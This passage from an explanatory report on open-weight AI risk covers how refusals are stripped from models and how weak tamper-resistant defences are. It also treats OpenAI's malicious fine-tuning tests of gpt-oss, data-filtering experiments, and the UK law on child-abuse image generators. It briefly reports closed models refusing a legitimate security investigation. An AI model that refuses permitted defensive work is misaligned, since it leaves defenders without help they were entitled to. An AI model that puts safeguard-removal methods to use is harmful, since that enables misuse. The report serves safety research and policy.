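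There is more evidence from real use for cyberattacks. CyberScoop wrote in November 2026 that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, had reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and thought good security practice would prevent nearly all those it had seen.

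This shows criminals using open models, but not necessarily copies with safeguards removed. They may not have needed such copies, because DeepSeek V4-Pro rarely refused AISI's hacking tasks in its original form. Attackers also had resold access to services whose owners could in principle detect them and close the accounts.

The evidence that modified copies have hurt people is much stronger for abuse images than for terrorism or hacking. Part of the difference may be that an abuse image circulating online is itself evidence investigators can see, while a conversation with a text model on someone's laptop leaves no public trace. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and it banned and reported the accounts, according to CBS News. Nobody can make the same discovery about a downloaded model, so a short list of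 known cases is weak evidence that misuse is rare.

### Lawful uses

Many people have legitimate reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. Tech Against Terrorism needed two copies with the safeguards removed for its own test. An ordinary model may refuse to help a moderator sort violent threats or a novelist write about a murder.

Security work has the same problem, because studying an attack can look like carrying one out. When OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable. The models' safeguards blocked the work as an attempted attack, so the investigators used open-weight models instead, CBS News reported. Those models may not have had their safeguards removed, but the episode shows why a defender might want a model whose refusals can be switched off. A ban on all copies without refusals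 would take that option from defenders, while criminals could keep using the copies they already had.

### What hosting platforms can do

Most people get modified copies from a few large websites, so those sites can do more than anyone else to slow the spread. They can remove a model, require users to ask for access before downloading it, or label it.

A hosting site can remove a model quickly. In June 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a text model trained on posts from one of 4chan's most abusive boards. Removal makes a model harder to find, which probably puts off casual users. But the site has to know which models to remove, and people who want a model may already have a copy.

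Users can also move banned models to another site. In May 2025 Civitai, a popular site for image models, banned models that imitate real people, under pressure from its payment processors. In July, 404 Media reported that Hugging Face was hosting more than 5,000 such models, which users had saved from Civitai and uploaded again.

A gated download, like the one for Apertus, suits a developer who wants to share a risky model with known researchers, but it does little about copies that someone passes on.

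Hugging Face has a warning label for models that are not suitable for all audiences, but such labels mostly rely on uploaders to describe their models honestly. The makers of "abliterated" models usually do, because they want people to find their work, which is why Casper could count them. Someone selling a model for child abuse has a strong reason to hide its purpose on a mainstream site.

A platform could test suspicious models instead of relying on names, but testing two million models would be expensive. Testing for abuse images also carried a legal risk in the UK, because a tester might create such an image and so commit a crime, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025). In November 2025 the government proposed a legal defence for AI developers and child-protection bodies that it authorises to do this testing.

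Cloud companies that run models for customers could also check who is making large-scale use of copies without safeguards, as Tech Against Terrorism recommends, though this would miss people who run them at home.

### The UK offence of possessing an image generator for child abuse

British law has long made it a crime to make, possess or distribute child sexual abuse images, including AI-made ones. It did not cover the models. Someone caught with a model fine-tuned to make abuse images, but with no images, had not committed an offence by having it. Parliament addressed this in section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which adds a new offence to the law of England and Wales. A person commits it by:

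- making or adapting a thing for use in creating child sexual abuse images, or in making it easier to create them;
- possessing, supplying or offering to supply a thing that someone has made or adapted for that use.

A "thing" can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, so it includes the weights of a fine-tuned model and a website that lets customers use one. The images include realistic pictures and some drawings and cartoons that the law already prohibits. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, with or without a fine. If a company commits the offence, a director or manager who consented to or connived in it is also guilty. UK nationals and UK companies can also commit the offence abroad.

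This is a rare example of a law that forbids having a particular model. The Home Office expected the UK to be the first country to outlaw possession of such tools, according to the BBC's *AI-generated child sex abuse images targeted with new laws*. Unlike a licence, the law does not rely on the developer to enforce it, and police could use it against someone who had never shown the model to anyone.

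Whether a model falls under the offence in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* depends on what it was made or adapted for. An ordinary copy of Stable Diffusion remains lawful, even though people have misused the model, because its developers made it for general use. A text model without refusals is also outside the offence unless someone adapted it to help create abuse images. The government's factsheet on the Act confirms that the offence targets offenders who optimise models for this purpose and will not criminalise AI developers.

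A case will be harder to prove if someone fine-tunes an image model on adult pornography and finds that it also produces sexual images of children on request. As section 72 is worded, that ability is not enough by itself, and prosecutors would have to show that someone made or adapted the model to produce such images. The training pictures, the model's name or a seller's advertisement could prove this. Without such evidence, prosecutors might find it difficult to establish the purpose from the weights alone.

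The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* provides several defences, which the accused must prove. People accused of possessing or supplying such a model have a defence if they neither knew nor had reason to suspect what it was. Someone who received it without asking has a defence to possession if they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Other defences cover the investigation of crime, the intelligence agencies and the online safety regulator, Ofcom. The Act also lets ministers authorise organisations to hold these models for purposes such as testing.

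A hosting site is not guilty if it did not know that a user had uploaded such a model and removes it promptly on finding out. This gives the site a strong reason to act on a warning from the IWF or the police. But the offence does not oblige it to search its collection, and a search may reveal illegal models that it would then have to remove.

Police still have to find the models on private devices. Another part of the same Act lets border officers require a traveller to unlock a phone or laptop if they reasonably suspect that it holds abuse images. The scan they use recognises only images already in a police database, so it would miss both newly generated pictures and the models themselves. Officers are more likely to find a model in a full search of a suspect's devices. Prosecutors could then charge the suspect under the new offence even if the search recovered no images.

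The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, but under section 255, the offence in section 72 takes effect only on a day that the government sets by regulations. The official online text of the Act still marked section 72 as not in force on 25 August. In October, The Free Press Journal wrote that the government had already made it illegal to adapt or distribute these models. Parliament had passed the law, but whether anyone can yet be prosecuted under it depends on whether the government has set a starting date since August.

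## OpenAI's gpt-oss: testing the worst version of a model before release

Developers usually test a model's safety by sending it harmful requests and counting the refusals. This makes sense for a closed model, because customers use the version the developer tested. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change it, so the count applies only to unaltered copies.

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at the non-profit FAR.AI measured how much such a test can miss. They tested models before and after removing the safeguards, and called the difference the safety gap. They scored each model by multiplying the share of dangerous requests it complied with by the share of multiple-choice questions it answered correctly on science relevant to weapons. Scores range from 0 to 1, and a model that always refuses scores 0 however much it knows.

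The tests covered five sizes of Meta's Llama 3. The smallest, with 1 billion weights, answered about 55 per cent of the biology questions correctly, and the largest, with 405 billion, about 85 per cent. Removing the safeguards barely changed these scores, but it raised compliance with harmful requests from under 5 per cent in most of the original models to as much as 95 per cent.

A rough calculation shows why a model's size matters. Suppose every model complied with 5 per cent of dangerous requests before its safeguards were removed and 95 per cent afterwards. The smallest model's score would rise from 0.03 to 0.52 and the largest model's from 0.04 to 0.81. The two would look about equally harmless in a test with safeguards on, but removing the safeguards would raise the small model's score by about 0.5 and the large one's by 0.77.

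The gap that Dombrowski and colleagues measured was also wider in larger models, both in Llama 3 and in Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the only other family they tested. Their score is a crude proxy, since the knowledge questions were harmless and guessing alone gets a quarter of them right. They looked for public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested open-weight models with the safeguards removed, and found none.

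### How OpenAI altered its own model

Besides removing a model's refusals, an attacker can train it to be better at harmful work. OpenAI tried both before it released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. These were its first open-weight language models since 2019. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's staff used "malicious fine-tuning" to make the larger model as dangerous as they could, and then measured the result.

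OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical skill, good equipment, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could afford a good deal of further training. OpenAI simulated the attacker using its own best training methods.

OpenAI's staff first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, with little effect on the model's general ability. The staff then trained two specialised versions, one on biology with a web browser and material from experts, and the other on hacking exercises with programming tools. OpenAI has not released either version.

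OpenAI wanted to know whether the altered models reached the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model at that level gives beginners meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get elsewhere. OpenAI also wanted to know whether gpt-oss would extend what people could already do with open-weight models. It therefore compared the altered versions with three other open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High.

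### The scores

The biology scores are percentages. OpenAI tested o3 with a browser and with its refusals removed, but tested the three rival open-weight models without a browser or any fine-tuning.

| Biology test | gpt-oss-120b as released | Altered gpt-oss-120b | Best rival open-weight model | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how, multiple choice | 68.0 | 75.7 | 74.6 (Kimi K2) | 76.9 | 80 |
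| Long written answers on biological threats | 0.0 | 71.5 | 76.8 (Qwen3 Thinking) | 72.0 | about 20 |
| ProtocolQA: errors in published laboratory procedures | 26.5 | 28.2 | 23.8 (DeepSeek R1-0528) | 39.2 | 54 |
| TroubleshootingBench: errors in unpublished procedures | 23.0 | 25.7 | 18.4 (DeepSeek R1-0528) | 32.2 | 36.4 |

The released model scored 0.0 on the long written answers because it refused to give them. Removing the refusals alone raised that score to 62.5, and adding the browser and extra biology training raised it another nine points. On the know-how test, nearly all the improvement came from the browser. An attacker would therefore get most of the benefit without collecting any biology data.

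Wallace and colleagues write that the altered model beat o3 by one point on the know-how test. But OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts o3 first on that test, as the table does. The two models' scores on it are too close to rank them, but o3 was clearly better at finding errors in laboratory procedures. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biotechnology risks, ran further tests and found the altered model generally better than DeepSeek R1-0528 but less reliable than o3.

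The hacking version improved very little. OpenAI tested it on "capture the flag" challenges, in which contestants break into deliberately vulnerable software to find hidden text. On the professional-level challenges, it scored three percentage points below o3, and its gain over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks without help.

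The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so removing refusals did not improve its results. The model failed mostly because of weaknesses that affect any long task, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three-quarters of them. Someone searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would probably attract attention.

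OpenAI concluded that the altered model was less capable than o3 overall, and therefore below the High capability threshold. It also concluded that the altered model added little to what other open-weight models could already do, apart from a possible small increase in biology. Both conclusions contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

### How well the results support release

The first conclusion depends on OpenAI's threshold for High, which the company has not published. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the methods before release and asked for clear criteria. OpenAI replied that it had set its biology thresholds in advance, but it did not disclose them or the reasoning behind them.

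METR noted that o3 had already passed the expert mark on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, which made ProtocolQA look especially important for a High rating. The altered gpt-oss scored only 28.2 on ProtocolQA, against 54 for experts, so OpenAI's conclusion is plausible, though outsiders cannot fully check it.

The review had other limits. OpenAI would consider only suggestions it could carry out in 14 working days, and it adopted 9 of METR's 17 suggestions. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. METR removed one reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request but says it did not change its conclusions. OpenAI did not ask METR to judge whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

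The second conclusion depended on timing. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, then added Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when they came out during testing. It cited both as confirmation that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the abilities of open-weight models in biology. If OpenAI had finished testing a few weeks earlier, gpt-oss would have appeared to add more risk.

The comparison was also uneven, because OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm but not the rival models. The rivals' worst versions were probably more capable than their scores suggest, so the comparison probably erred on the side of caution by overstating how much harmful capability gpt-oss added.

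### When small steps add up

The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) described a high-level consensus that open releases should be judged by their marginal risk. The objection is that this standard lets each release justify the next, because once a developer publishes a slightly more dangerous model, that model becomes the baseline for its successors.

OpenAI's own results provide a starting point for an example. On TroubleshootingBench, the best rival open-weight model scored 18.4 and gpt-oss, as released, scored 23.0, an increase of 4.6 points. Suppose three more developers each release a model that improves on the last by the same amount:

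1. The next model scores 27.6.
2. The one after that scores 32.2, as high as o3 in 2025.
3. The third scores 36.8, just above the expert mark of 36.4.

Each developer could truthfully report that it had added only 4.6 points. Together with gpt-oss, they would have doubled the original score and passed the level that OpenAI uses as a warning sign. These steps are hypothetical, and one test score does not measure a model's danger, but small increases can add up in the same way under any measure that compares a model only with its latest rivals.

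The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk can add up to a substantial one. Wallace and colleagues make the same point about their own method. They recommend that developers also consider absolute risk, meaning how dangerous the model is regardless of what else is available.

Defenders of release reply that withholding one model changes little when people can download an equally capable one. If OpenAI had kept gpt-oss private, someone looking for help with biology could have used Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking instead. Everyone else would have lost benefits such as a free model that came close to o3 in OpenAI's tests on health questions. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes a similar argument.

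This argument is good for a model that has equals, but much weaker for the first open-weight model to reach a dangerous ability. An equally capable closed model doesn't fully count as an equal, because the closed model's developer can still watch for misuse. The argument also doesn't remove the problem of accumulation, since every developer in the example could have used it.

A fixed limit on absolute ability would stop the accumulation if all developers observed it. A company that observed it alone would mainly be giving up influence and users, unless it was well ahead of its competitors. The risk that open-weight models add, compared with closed ones, is also hard to establish, and Casper and colleagues still list it as an open question.

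### A developer's best attempt is a lower bound

For its tests, OpenAI's staff made the most dangerous version of gpt-oss they could in the time they had, but other people may make a more dangerous one. The staff used fairly small sets of training examples and simple tools, and they did not try adding back the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also used gpt-oss by itself, although an attacker could combine it with other models.

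An attacker also has more time and, eventually, better tools, so a test from August 2025 cannot establish the most that someone will do with the same files in 2028. METR noted that OpenAI's imagined attacker did not cover the possibility that a biology company would retrain the model extensively for its own research and publish the result. Someone with far less money could then start from that version.

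OpenAI's attempt probably went further than most would-be attackers could, though, because few criminals have a million dollars for computing, access to expert biology data and the skills of a leading AI laboratory. The result is therefore fairly reassuring about beginners working in 2025, but much less so about governments or about what beginners can do once better-equipped people have published their work.

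### Worst-case testing since gpt-oss

UK AISI recommends testing open-weight models after adversarial fine-tuning, and giving outside auditors full access so they can examine modified versions. Few developers seem to have adopted anything as thorough. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (2026), published by the American research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues argue that existing evaluations mostly suit closed models and miss risks specific to open weights. They proposed four practices and reviewed 37 open-weight model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

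Cost is a likely reason, since few developers could repeat OpenAI's experiment for every release. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) separately proposes starting with cheap tests and moving to expensive ones only if the model does well, because a model that clearly fails simple tasks is unlikely to manage real ones. For open-weight models, testers would have to remove the refusals first, or they might mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. Without that step, the released gpt-oss would have looked harmless, because it scored 0.0 on the long written answers.

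The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* would instead make testing more intensive the closer a model comes to the best closed models, with the most intensive checks for any that surpass them. That saves effort, but it brings back the problem of a moving baseline, because an open-weight model that always stayed a few months behind would never qualify for the strictest checks, however dangerous it became.

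Another proposal concerns the attacker. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers vague, which makes their results hard to interpret or compare. Zhang would have them specify six things before testing starts:

- technical skill;
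- prior knowledge of the field, such as biology;
- organisation;
- equipment and other infrastructure;
- money;
- the time available.

OpenAI described its attacker's skill, equipment and money but not how long the attacker would keep trying. A detailed profile would tell readers which attackers the result applies to, though it would not make the test more powerful. Developers could publish the profile before testing, as medical researchers publish their analysis plan before a trial.

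Open-weight models have changed faster than the testing, so OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss was safe enough to release offers little guidance about current models, which need tests of their own. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, gpt-oss-120b scored 80.1 per cent, while Keenable's *Thirteen open-weight models over 30B now ship permissively* lists Kimi K3 at 93.5. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that another open-weight model, GLM-5.3, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update.

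Wallace and colleagues expected this. They wrote that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach High, and safe releases would then probably require new methods, such as safeguards that withstand further training. OpenAI had already halved the biology-related material in gpt-oss's training data, but the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a comparable OpenAI model trained without that cut. Researchers filtered data much more heavily in the Deep Ignorance experiment, as Moonshot AI later did with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

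## Deep Ignorance and Kimi K3.1 Pro: leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

By the time a developer teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, the model has often already learned the answers. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Jain and colleagues (2023), who wrote that fine-tuning typically puts a thin "wrapper" around abilities the model still has, and that a little more training on a related task brings them back.

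Some researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which the developer simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights so that the attack achieves little. The method was meant to protect both refusals and restrictions on knowledge about weapons. The researchers reported that it was the first to withstand their tests, and they took this as a sign that the problem could be solved.

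In December 2024, Qi and colleagues found that defences of this kind looked stronger than they were because they are very hard to test properly. According to O'Brien and colleagues, Qi's team and another led by Che found that the 2024 method held up poorly against fine-tuning. It also made the model's writing less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. Other defences added after training typically failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning (a step is one update of the weights). *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports the same weakness in newer defences.

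### The Deep Ignorance experiment

O'Brien and colleagues, most of whom worked at AISI or the non-profit research group EleutherAI, tried to keep the knowledge out of the model from the start. They chose facts about biology that are relevant to weapons but fairly harmless by themselves, such as how laboratories use viruses to carry genes into cells.

To find the documents to remove, Deep Ignorance used a language model to list specialist terms from 24,453 texts on the subject. A simple program then searched all the training documents for those terms. About 92 per cent contained fewer than two of them and were kept without further checks. A small language model, trained on about 198,000 examples, could then read the flagged documents and keep harmless ones, such as a school textbook that mentions pathogens. This second check took less than 1 per cent as much computing as training the main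 model.

For most of the training text, about 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words), the researchers removed every flagged document without using the second check. They compared a strict and a lenient filter only on the last 50 billion tokens, which contained more specialised material. The strict filter again removed every flagged document, while the lenient one used the second check and removed about half as much. Both filters tended to remove too much, including a good deal of harmless biology.

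The researchers then trained models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, including one on the unfiltered text. To compare filtering with a safeguard added afterwards, they also used circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful material. Earlier work had found this to be the most tamper-resistant method of its kind.

All the models took a public test of weapons-related biology with four options per question. Always picking the longest answer would score 46 per cent, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a stricter version, with 1,076 questions, that never showed the model the options side by side.

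| Test | Unfiltered model with circuit breaking | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | Did better than filtering at hiding the knowledge on the multiple-choice version, slightly worse on the stricter one | Scored no better than chance on the stricter version |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated text | Protection soon disappeared | No change |
| Fine-tuning on weapons-related biology | Protection lasted less than a tenth as long as filtering | Still resistant after 10,000 steps |
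| A passage containing the answer | Mostly failed to use it | Used it to answer |
| Fine-tuning and a passage together | Answered | Answered |

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one in 53 subjects outside biology and in tests of common sense and reading.

The second row of the table matters for ordinary users, such as a company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents. The company would probably remove circuit breaking by accident. It could not accidentally undo data filtering, because its documents would contain no weapons-related biology for the model to learn.

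In the longest attack, the researchers trained the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of biology text, which took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. The test ended after the models had gone through the whole collection twice, so the protection may fail soon after that point or last much longer.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many. An attacker who can manage 100 steps can almost certainly manage thousands more at little extra cost. They think finding good text to train on would be harder. The collection they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. But only one person has to do this work and publish the retrained model for others to use it.

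### What a filtered model can still do

The developer of a filtered model cannot control what people later show it. To measure the effect of supplying missing information, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models answered well. Someone could get the same effect by connecting an open-weight model to a search engine.

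They point out that a person who can find the right paper can also read it without the model's help, which limits the added danger. That is fair for a simple question that one paragraph can answer. It is less reassuring for a beginner who has found 50 papers and doesn't understand them, since explaining difficult papers is one of the things language models do best.

Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using dangerous passages, so the two methods cover some of each other's weaknesses. But an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied those passages defeated both methods.

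Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that the models were sometimes easier to trick than models trained on it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can learn to be abusive, or to go along with a harmful request, without training on any particular document. A precise scientific fact comes from a few documents, which a filter has some chance of finding.

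Deep Ignorance also tested teaching the models false biology, on the theory that a model with wrong beliefs would be harder to retrain than an ignorant one. This failed, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because they made the models more familiar with the subject.

The models were small and fairly weak, and the researchers never trained them to hold a conversation. OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss shows that filtering can achieve very little in a stronger model. Casper and colleagues think the difference may come from how developers filter. They think the evidence so far suggests that removing a whole scientific field gives durable protection, while removing a narrow topic within a field does not. But developers seldom publish how much they removed or how.

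### Anthropic's smaller effect

Anthropic published a similar experiment in August 2025, the same month as *Deep Ignorance*. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models from scratch. They trained one model in each pair on ordinary text and the other on text without the documents that a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) had marked as harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

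Filtering lowered accuracy on questions about such weapons from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Anthropic describes this as a reduction of a third, because guessing would score 25 per cent and the model lost 2.9 of the 8.7 points it had above that. Scores for general knowledge, programming and prose did not fall significantly. The result is much weaker than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, but the unfiltered model had little of this knowledge to lose.

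Harmful text was difficult to recognise. The most accurate of the six kinds of classifier that Chen and colleagues tried used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's leading models. It was too expensive to run on all the training text, so they tried it as a second check after a cheaper classifier. The model trained on the filtered text scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than a model trained without filtering. They suspect that they had tested the classifiers on the wrong kind of text, because language models had written the sample documents and real ones looked different.

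They did not test whether fine-tuning could restore the lost knowledge. This omission matters less to Anthropic, whose models are closed, than it would to a developer about to publish its weights.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking skill

Moonshot AI applied the idea to a far larger model and to knowledge of hacking. It launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and said it would publish the weights by 4 November. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with extensive further training.

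As Moonshot AI added this training, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced the improvement to security-related text in the general training data and to security exercises used in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and its successes shape the weights. Moonshot AI removed the security material from both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

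Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without these cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system. For each flaw, each model received the program and a short hint and had three attempts to produce a working attack. The uncut version succeeded in 90.5 per cent of the tasks and the released model in 81 per cent. For comparison, Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives scores of 33.3 per cent for Kimi K3 and 85.7 per cent for V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model from DeepSeek.

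The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. Kimi K3.1 Pro could still attack four out of five targets and was much better at this than Kimi K3, the model it replaced. Without the cuts, its lead over Kimi K3 would have been 57 points, and they removed about a sixth of that.

Moonshot AI told reporters that it did not want its open weights to advance the absolute limit of cyber ability, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. This is a more modest aim than making the model harmless, and the cuts helped meet it by moving the model from above DeepSeek's to below it. Moonshot AI also argued that Kimi K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. As with marginal risk, though, the acceptable level of ability rises every time another company releases a better model.

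### Why hacking is harder to filter than biology

The scores suggest that removing security material cannot do much more than this. Kimi K3 scored 33.3 per cent, and the released model scored 81 per cent after further training on data from which Moonshot AI had removed the security material it found. Either the filter missed a lot, or most of the improvement came from better programming ability. Maier favours the second explanation and thinks the improvement was a by-product of broad training on code.

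That would make sense, because attacking a program and repairing it often begin with the same work. A programmer fixing a fault has to read the code, notice where it handles unexpected input badly, and work out what happens next, and so does an attacker. If a developer removed every article about hacking from the training data, a model that had learned to find and fix faults would still have much of an attacker's skill. To take that away, the developer would have to remove a large part of what makes the model useful to programmers.

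Dangerous biology depends more on particular facts, and a chatbot can do its usual work very well without them. Biologists would miss some of this knowledge, and it can't be cleanly separated from medicine, but far fewer people would be affected. Casper and colleagues still consider it an open question whether filtering can limit an ability like hacking, which overlaps so much with defending computer systems.

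Removing the skill would also hurt defenders. Moonshot AI says open-weight models help organisations check their own software, including old programs that rarely get attention. The Chinese company Z.ai did the opposite and trained its open-weight model GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Moonshot AI also made its cuts later than *Deep Ignorance* did. Kimi K3.1 Pro started from a finished model, Kimi K3, so the cuts could not remove anything that model had already learned. A company that wanted to follow *Deep Ignorance* more closely would have to filter the text for a new model and train it from the beginning, which costs far more. Maier still thinks the comparison is valuable, because developers rarely publish results both with and without a safeguard, and suggests that others report the same figures.

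### Does filtering work better in larger models?

Since the experiments in 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether filtering will keep working as models grow.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) gives grounds for optimism. Its method removes individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a developer can keep the harmless parts of a text. The researchers used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their filtered model with 1.8 billion weights was about as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models.

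Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beyond Data Filtering* that larger models learn more from each example. A filter always misses some documents, and a few that would teach a small model nothing may be enough to teach a large one dangerous knowledge. Labelling trillions of tokens accurately is also expensive.

Both can be right, because the optimistic result compares a filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found that filtering put larger models further behind their unfiltered equivalents, but that larger filtered models were still better at the forbidden subject than smaller filtered ones. For someone worried about misuse, what the filtered model can do matters more than how far it falls behind an unfiltered one.

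O'Brien, who led the *Deep Ignorance* experiment, wrote on the forum LessWrong that he worried companies were treating filtering as a complete solution. He thinks aggressive filtering may work for a while but will fail as models improve, because attackers can still supply the missing text or train the model on it. Nobody yet knows how to reliably stop a model from learning the material later or reasoning about it when someone provides it, and he wants developers of open-weight models to invest heavily in methods that also do this.

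### Putting dangerous skills in removable parts

Another drawback for the developer is that filtering withholds the knowledge from every user. A vaccine laboratory may have good reasons to want a model that understands dangerous viruses, and a company that filters would have to train a second model to serve the laboratory.

Roland and colleagues, at Anthropic and the American company AE Studio, published a possible answer in July 2026. For each dangerous subject, their method, called GRAM, adds a small group of weights to every layer of the model. When the model trains on text about viruses, it can use everything it has learned so far, but most of what it learns from that text is stored in the virus group. The developer can later delete this group, which removes most of that knowledge, or keep it for customers it trusts. With four groups, one training run gives 16 possible versions of the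 model.

The researchers tested this on a model with 800 million weights, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised kind of computer code. Deleting a group worked nearly as well as never training on the subject, and general performance hardly changed. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on the forbidden material, GRAM resisted about as well as filtering did. With a method that tried to erase the knowledge after training, the model recovered almost all of it.

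GRAM did better than filtering when the researchers removed the labels from half of the training text. A filter lets unlabelled dangerous text through, and the whole model learns from it. With GRAM, the model still tended to store that knowledge in the right group. GRAM could therefore help with the overlooked documents that worry Shilov and colleagues.

For an open release, the developer would delete the dangerous groups before publishing the weights and keep the complete model on its own servers. This would give defenders access to the full abilities without giving everyone access, but a hospital or small company running its own copy would get the weaker version. AE Studio's *GRAM momentum edition* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the method a promising way to make open-weight models safer.

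Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its products. The largest test model had 5 billion weights (Kimi K3 has more than 500 times as many), and the researchers have not yet worked out how to turn such a model into a chatbot. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* also raises the possibility that some abilities are too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them. Hacking may well be one of these. The cybersecurity test measured how well the model predicted text on the subject, and a model could do badly at that and still program well enough to write an attack.

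## GLM-5.3: a delayed release, a security clause and the tests that followed

A developer that finds a dangerous ability in a finished model can still choose when to publish the weights and who uses the model first. Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu AI, faced that choice with GLM-5.3 in August 2026.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it ran more security checks and strengthened the safeguards. At first, only selected partners and verified users would get the model's most sensitive cybersecurity functions, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. Z.ai then widened access through its own service and published the weights on Hugging Face on 28 August, a day after it released a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash.

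Z.ai acknowledged at the announcement that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public, Axios reported. The two weeks were therefore its last chance to learn anything that could affect the release.

### Better at finding flaws than at exploiting them

GLM-5.3 is built on the same base model as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June. All the improvement came from further training. Z.ai had deliberately let the model practise security tasks, but it writes on the model's page, *GLM-5.3*, that hacking ability developed "faster than we expected" as it increased this training.

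Z.ai published GLM-5.3's scores on two separate skills: finding flaws in programs and writing exploits, which are working attacks that use those flaws. It compared the model with two closed models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known flaws in real software (per cent) | 77.2 | 84.5 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
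| ExploitBench: progress towards working exploits (per cent) | 24.4 | 54.4 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| ExploitGym: exploitation tasks solved within six hours, out of 869 | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

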